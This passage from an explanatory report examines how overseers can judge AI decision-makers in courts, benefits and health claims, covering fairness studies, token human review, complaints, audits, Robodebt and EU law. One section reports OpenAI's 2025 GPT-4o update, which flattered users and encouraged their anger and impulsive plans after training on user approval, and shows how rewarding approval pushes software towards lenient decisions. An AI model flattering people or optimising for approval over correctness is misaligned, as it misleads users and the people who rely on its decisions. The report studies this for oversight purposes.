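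In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human with an algorithm's recommendation. Having a human decide with an algorithm's recommendation eliminated the human–AI fairness gap, even when the human did very little checking. In a talk of the same title on an earlier version of the research, Hermstrüwer (2026) explained that some participants read about a thorough human review and others about a brief one.

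The participants were again onlookers, and the study compared kinds of decision-maker, not winners and losers. The results therefore show that a human signature can remove the AI's disadvantage with the public, but not that people who lose under a hybrid procedure keep their trust.

Two smaller studies also suggest that people value human involvement. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to evaluate a legal decision and varied only what they were told about its source. People rated AI judges as less fair in their procedure and their treatment of the parties, and rated hybrid decisions much like human ones. But a typical group had fewer than 100 people, so the study could have missed a gap as small as the one in the John Smith experiments. An earlier vignette study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, which Barysė and Sarel summarise, found that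 people preferred an algorithm combined with a high degree of human involvement to a purely human decision.

The loan experiment, in which human oversight made no clear difference, looks like an exception. It was much smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect. People may also expect a human judge in a criminal court but not a human loan officer at a bank. It may also matter who the human is. In 2025 Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people and then surveyed 223 about algorithms that help officials enforce a public policy. The decision-maker's profile affected how able, benevolent and honest people thought they were, while the type of algorithm and the source of its data did not. Views of ability and honesty explained the profile's effect on perceived fairness.

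Trust may also depend on which tasks the AI performs. Barysė and Sarel asked 296 people how much automation would give the fairest result at each stage of a judge's work. Respondents favoured a middle level for gathering information, and less for analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying that decision out. Those in legal professions were especially wary of automation at the last stage, which includes writing up the verdict. The AAA's software summarises the parties' arguments, which is close to what respondents accepted, but it also drafts the award. No respondent had a case before a court that used such a system, so none had a result to react to.

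Human review did not reassure everyone equally. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer likewise reported that Black participants rated hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did. Black participants may be less confident that a human judge will correct a biased algorithm. If so, a brief review would least reassure some of the people with the most reason to fear a biased decision. An average over all participants would not show this.

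More seriously, participants did not seem to care how thorough the review was. Chen and colleagues call this danger human-washing, in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A clinician who reread every file would catch most of the software's 35 wrong refusals, and those patients would get the injection. One who signed every decision without checking it would catch none, yet onlookers might rate the two procedures as equally fair.

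A patient who later learns that the clinician never opened the file has reason to distrust the clinician as well as the software. The participants in these experiments knew the review was brief and accepted it, but the request the clinician had refused was not their own.

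## What overseers can learn from trust and complaints

If onlookers consider a brief human review as fair as a thorough one, an agency can improve its ratings by adding a brief review, without correcting any decisions. That is a problem for overseers (the officials, regulators and auditors who judge whether an AI decision-maker is working properly). Trust ratings and complaint counts are quick and easy to collect, whereas checking decisions against the rules takes skilled people and a lot of time.

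People trust a decision-maker more when it decides in their favour, but a favourable decision is not necessarily correct. Average trust can therefore rise while decisions get worse, or fall while they get better, so trust ratings are not a substitute for measuring correctness.

### Whether refused people can spot mistakes

Good evidence, including the German seminar experiment, supports the premise that trust follows favourability, but the outcome isn't the only influence on trust. Among the Dutch litigants, perceived fairness predicted trust in the judge better than the outcome did. Overseers could therefore use ratings to learn something about how people experience the procedure. But a procedure can seem better without producing better decisions. Merely mentioning the "applicable regulations" made the letters in Henning and Langenbach's experiment seem fairer.

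Favourable decisions and refusals can both be wrong. People can sometimes tell when they have been wrongly refused, and their ratings would then partly reflect real errors. For example, a patient who has had the required test knows that a refusal for not having had it is mistaken.

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. She asked how the firm had reached its rating. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". One Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, and a second noticed that the information she had received suggested she was creditworthy, which contradicted the rating. Her complaint exposed a discrepancy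 that satisfied customers had no reason to look for, although the discrepancy doesn't prove that the rating was wrong.

A drop in trust among refused people can be a useful warning of errors, but it is unreliable because people who overestimate their own case will also see mistakes where there are none. Approved people are even less useful for finding errors, since they seldom ask how the decision was made.

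Trust ratings can also match error rates by coincidence. If most claims deserve approval, as when 700 of the 1,000 requests met the rules, the refusals contain more mistakes, and refused people also trust the AI less. If few claims deserve approval, the approvals contain more mistakes, but approved people will probably still trust it more.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Unlike a rating, a complaint is about a particular decision that someone can check, but most complaints come from people who lost. A patient whose request the company wrongly approves has no reason to complain and probably doesn't know about the mistake, even if the injection does them no good. Medicare pays for the injection, but nobody at CMS rereads every approved file.

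Wrongly favourable decisions are much more likely to be discovered when there is an opposing party. If an arbitrator wrongly awards a builder $50,000, the customer who has to pay will object. Every mistake about who owes what in a two-party dispute harms someone who knows about the case. Visa applications and Medicare requests have no opposing party, so overseers who rely on complaints will hear about wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals.

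Appeals do find mistakes, but the clinician in the earlier example could correct nearly all the wrongful refusals only because every refused patient appealed. In practice, some people won't know how to appeal or won't have the time. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 patients in each of two towns, and 40 complain in the first town but only 10 in the second. The agency may conclude that the software works better in the second town. Even if every refused patient appealed, the wrongful approvals would remain.

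### Two systems compared

In this invented example, two AI systems each decide the same 10,000 claims, of which 7,000 deserve approval under the rules. Under both systems, 20% of refused claimants complain, whether or not the refusal was right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims wrongly refused | 350 | 700 |
| Claims wrongly granted | 600 | 60 |
| Total errors | 950 | 760 |
| Total refusals | 2,750 | 3,640 |
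| Complaints | 550 | 728 |
| Errors expected in 200 random grants | 17 | 2 |
| Errors expected in 200 random refusals | 25 | 38 |

System A makes more errors but draws fewer complaints, because it refuses fewer people. An overseer who compared only complaints would choose it. Rereading 200 randomly chosen grants from each system would reveal the difference in errors.

The problem would remain even if claimants never complained about sound refusals. If every wrongly refused person complained and nobody else did, A would draw 350 complaints and B would draw 700. The overseer would then know exactly how many wrongful refusals each had made, but would still know nothing about A's 600 wrongful grants.

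Complaints can also rise when the software hasn't changed. System A wrongly refuses 5% of deserving claims and wrongly grants 20% of undeserving ones. If only 5,000 of next year's 10,000 claims deserve approval, A will refuse 4,250 people and draw 850 complaints, up from 550. Yet it will wrongly refuse 250 people, down from 350.

Which system is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the number of errors. A wrongful refusal may do more harm than a wrongful grant, because a patient who goes without treatment may suffer a good deal, while an unnecessary payment costs each taxpayer almost nothing. If one wrongful refusal is as bad as two wrongful grants, A's errors are equivalent to 1,300 wrongful grants and B's to 1,460, so A is better. The two systems are equally bad when a wrongful refusal counts about 1.5 times as much as a wrongful grant. Auditors can count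 the errors, but someone still has to decide how much each kind matters, and the answer will differ between a back injection and a prisoner's release.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they declared. The software used a simple calculation rather than machine learning, but it determined whether people owed money, often without staff examining the case first.

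The calculation spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Welfare payments depended on what people earned in each fortnight, which could be very different from the average. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other half. The software would average their A$26,000 and treat them as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. They would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

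Complaints should reveal this kind of error better than any other. The scheme looked only for overpayments, so the people it wronged had received a demand for money and often knew it was false. By January 2017 their complaints were widely reported, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, was looking into the scheme. In a report that April, the Ombudsman criticised how the agency treated and informed people but did not decide whether averaging was lawful.

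In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the same calculation for everyone else. Rulings at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them.

In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

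The complaints were right, but the government took almost three years to act on them, partly because officials could treat each successful challenge as a correction to one person's debt. Because the government applied the same calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, one sound ruling against that calculation was evidence about all of them. Checking a random sample of debts against payslips would have shown how common the error was without waiting for people to object. But the lawyers' early warning suggests that a lack of information was only part of the problem, and an audit would not have helped if officials had ignored it too.

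### What happens when approval is the target

Ratings can do more damage if a company uses them to train or adjust the software. An invented example shows why. Suppose approved claimants rate the system at 80 out of 100 whether or not they deserved approval. Refused claimants rate it at 50 if the refusal was right and 20 if it was wrong, so they recognise every mistake. Here are the average ratings for the 10,000 claims:

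| System | Errors | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 71.0 |
| System A | 950 | 70.7 |
| System B | 760 | 67.0 |
| Approves everything | 3,000 | 80.0 |

The system that approves every claim gets the best rating, even though refused claimants in this example can always tell whether their refusal was correct. Approving a claim that should have been refused raises that claimant's rating from 50 to 80. This pressure towards leniency would disappear only if people were as content with a deserved refusal as with an undeserved approval.

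A company probably wouldn't tune its software on approval alone, but rewarding approval as well as correct decisions still shifts what the software decides. Suppose the software earns 1 point for each correct decision and a bonus of *b* points for each grant, because grants please people. If a claim has an estimated probability *p* of deserving to be granted, the expected score is *p* + *b* points for granting it and 1 − *p* for refusing it. The software will score best by granting every claim for which *p* is greater than (1 − *b*)/2.

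| Bonus for each grant | Grants a claim if its chance of being deserving exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 0% |

Nobody has to decide to be lenient for this to happen. Each increase in the weight on approval makes the software grant weaker claims.

OpenAI saw something comparable in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring answers with several reward signals, then making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting excessive agreeableness.

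Before the launch, the small group of users who tried OpenAI's model seemed to like it. The company's automated evaluations generally looked good, although none of the ones it used to approve launches measured agreeableness. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, began withdrawing it within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

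OpenAI's update shows that a company can make user approval one of several training targets, get good test results and still end up with a model that pleases people at the expense of something more important. The episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also involved a chat assistant, whose users are not waiting for a ruling as people in adjudication are.

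In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with a chatbot, since users can regret bad advice. It would help much less with an adjudicator, because a person who wrongly receives a benefit may stay happy about it for years.

If a company tunes its software for approval, the effect on decisions depends on whose approval it seeks. Tuning to please the agency that pays for claims would push the software towards refusals, and the WISeR companies' pay already gives them some reason to refuse. Tuning to reduce complaints would favour leniency, but it would also reward a company for making complaints harder to submit. In arbitration, one party's satisfaction with a win would roughly offset the other's disappointment, but a service that tuned on both parties'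 ratings might still drift towards compromise awards, even when one side was entirely right.

### Better uses of ratings, audits and appeals

Overseers can learn more from trust ratings by reporting them separately for approved and refused people. If approved people average 70 and refused people average 50, an increase in refusals from 30% to 50% lowers the overall average from 64 to 60, although neither group has become less trusting. The overall average can also stay at 64 while trust among refused people drops from 50 to 40, if refusals fall from 30% to 20%. A change within one group is a reason to look at the files, but it doesn't prove error, because the people refused this year may differ from those refused last year.

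Auditors should preferably reread their sample without seeing what the software decided. The sample must be random and include both grants and refusals. For the invented systems, 200 grants from each would almost certainly be enough to tell A from B, because their error rates are so different (8% and 1%). Refusals need a larger sample because the wrongful refusal rates are closer, at 13% and 19%. Samples of 200 refusals from each system would give a statistically clear difference less than half the time, and samples of 500 would do so about four times in five.

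Auditors make mistakes too, and this matters most when the system's own errors are rare. If an auditor is right 95% of the time, about 12 of the 200 grants from System B will look wrong, although only 2 are. For System A, about 25 will look wrong, and about 16 of those are. If a second independent auditor reread only the files the first one flagged, the totals would fall to about 2 for System B and 15 for System A.

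Agencies can also track how many appeals succeed. A high rate is worrying, but it doesn't equal the share of refusals that were wrong. Suppose 40% of wrongly refused claimants appeal and 15% of rightly refused ones do, and the appeals body is always right. It would then reverse 28% of the appeals against System A, although only 13% of A's refusals were wrong. If people with strong claims were less likely to appeal, perhaps because they were too ill, the rate would understate the problem. Auditing some refusals that nobody appealed would show whether the rate is too high or too low. Robodebt suggests that one successful appeal about how the software works should also trigger a check of every similar case.

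Where a human has the final say, overseers need to know whether that person changes any results. If System A's software proposed its 2,750 refusals to a clinician who read every file carefully, the clinician should overturn roughly 350 of them. A clinician who overturned only 5 would probably be signing without reading. But a low count can also mean that the software is very accurate, because even a careful reviewer would then rarely overturn anything. A more direct test of whether the clinician is reading the files is to add some fictional ones with known mistakes to the queue and count how many the clinician catches.

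### What European law requires

Two European Union laws are relevant to these checks. The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. Neither law protects the patients in Ohio, but they are among the most detailed rules on automated decisions.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or override the output. High-risk systems include many used in migration, the administration of justice and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

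Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in those fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs a system in 2026 could therefore run it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

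Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, if they consider the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. The organisation using the system must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone who is pleased with a decision has no such right, so Article 86 will not help overseers find requests that were wrongly granted.

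The right in the European Union's *Article 86* takes effect on 2 August 2026, and the amending law did not postpone it. But the right may have little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. An organisation could also argue that the exemption for older systems covers Article 86 as well as Article 14.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where the law authorises the decision,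 that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 can apply to a decision even when a human signs off on it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 Court of Justice ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could apply to software whose recommendations a clinician almost always follows.

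In the Austrian phone contract case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain, in a form people can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data could be. Such an explanation is close to one of the kinds of reasons that raised fairness ratings in Henning and Langenbach's experiment. The Court said the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest the decision, so an explanation is meant to expose mistakes, whether or not it raises trust.

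A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union. But getting an explanation can take years. The Austrian court had ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice explained what the company had to tell her.

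The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that would change Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early draft from the member states' governments appeared to drop those changes. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports, so the existing Article 22 still applied.

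These laws overlap only partly with the checks that would reveal errors:

| Check | Nearest European rule | What the rule does not expressly require |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trust ratings for approved and refused people | None | Any measure of trust |
| Random audits of grants and refusals | Monitoring of high-risk systems in use (AI Act, Article 72) | Rereading a sample of grants |
| Success rate of appeals | Right to contest some automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Counting successful challenges |
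| Tests of human reviewers | Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Evidence that reviewers catch mistakes |

The rights to an explanation and to contest a decision depend on a dissatisfied person using them, so, like complaints, they don't reveal problems in decisions that people are satisfied with. People can also complain to national regulators under the AI Act, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in the summer of 2026 that several countries had not yet appointed theirs.

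Monitoring under Article 72 of the EU AI Act does not depend on complaints, which makes it the most promising place for audits of wrongful grants. The supplier of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, and the template could include random sampling of both grants and refusals.
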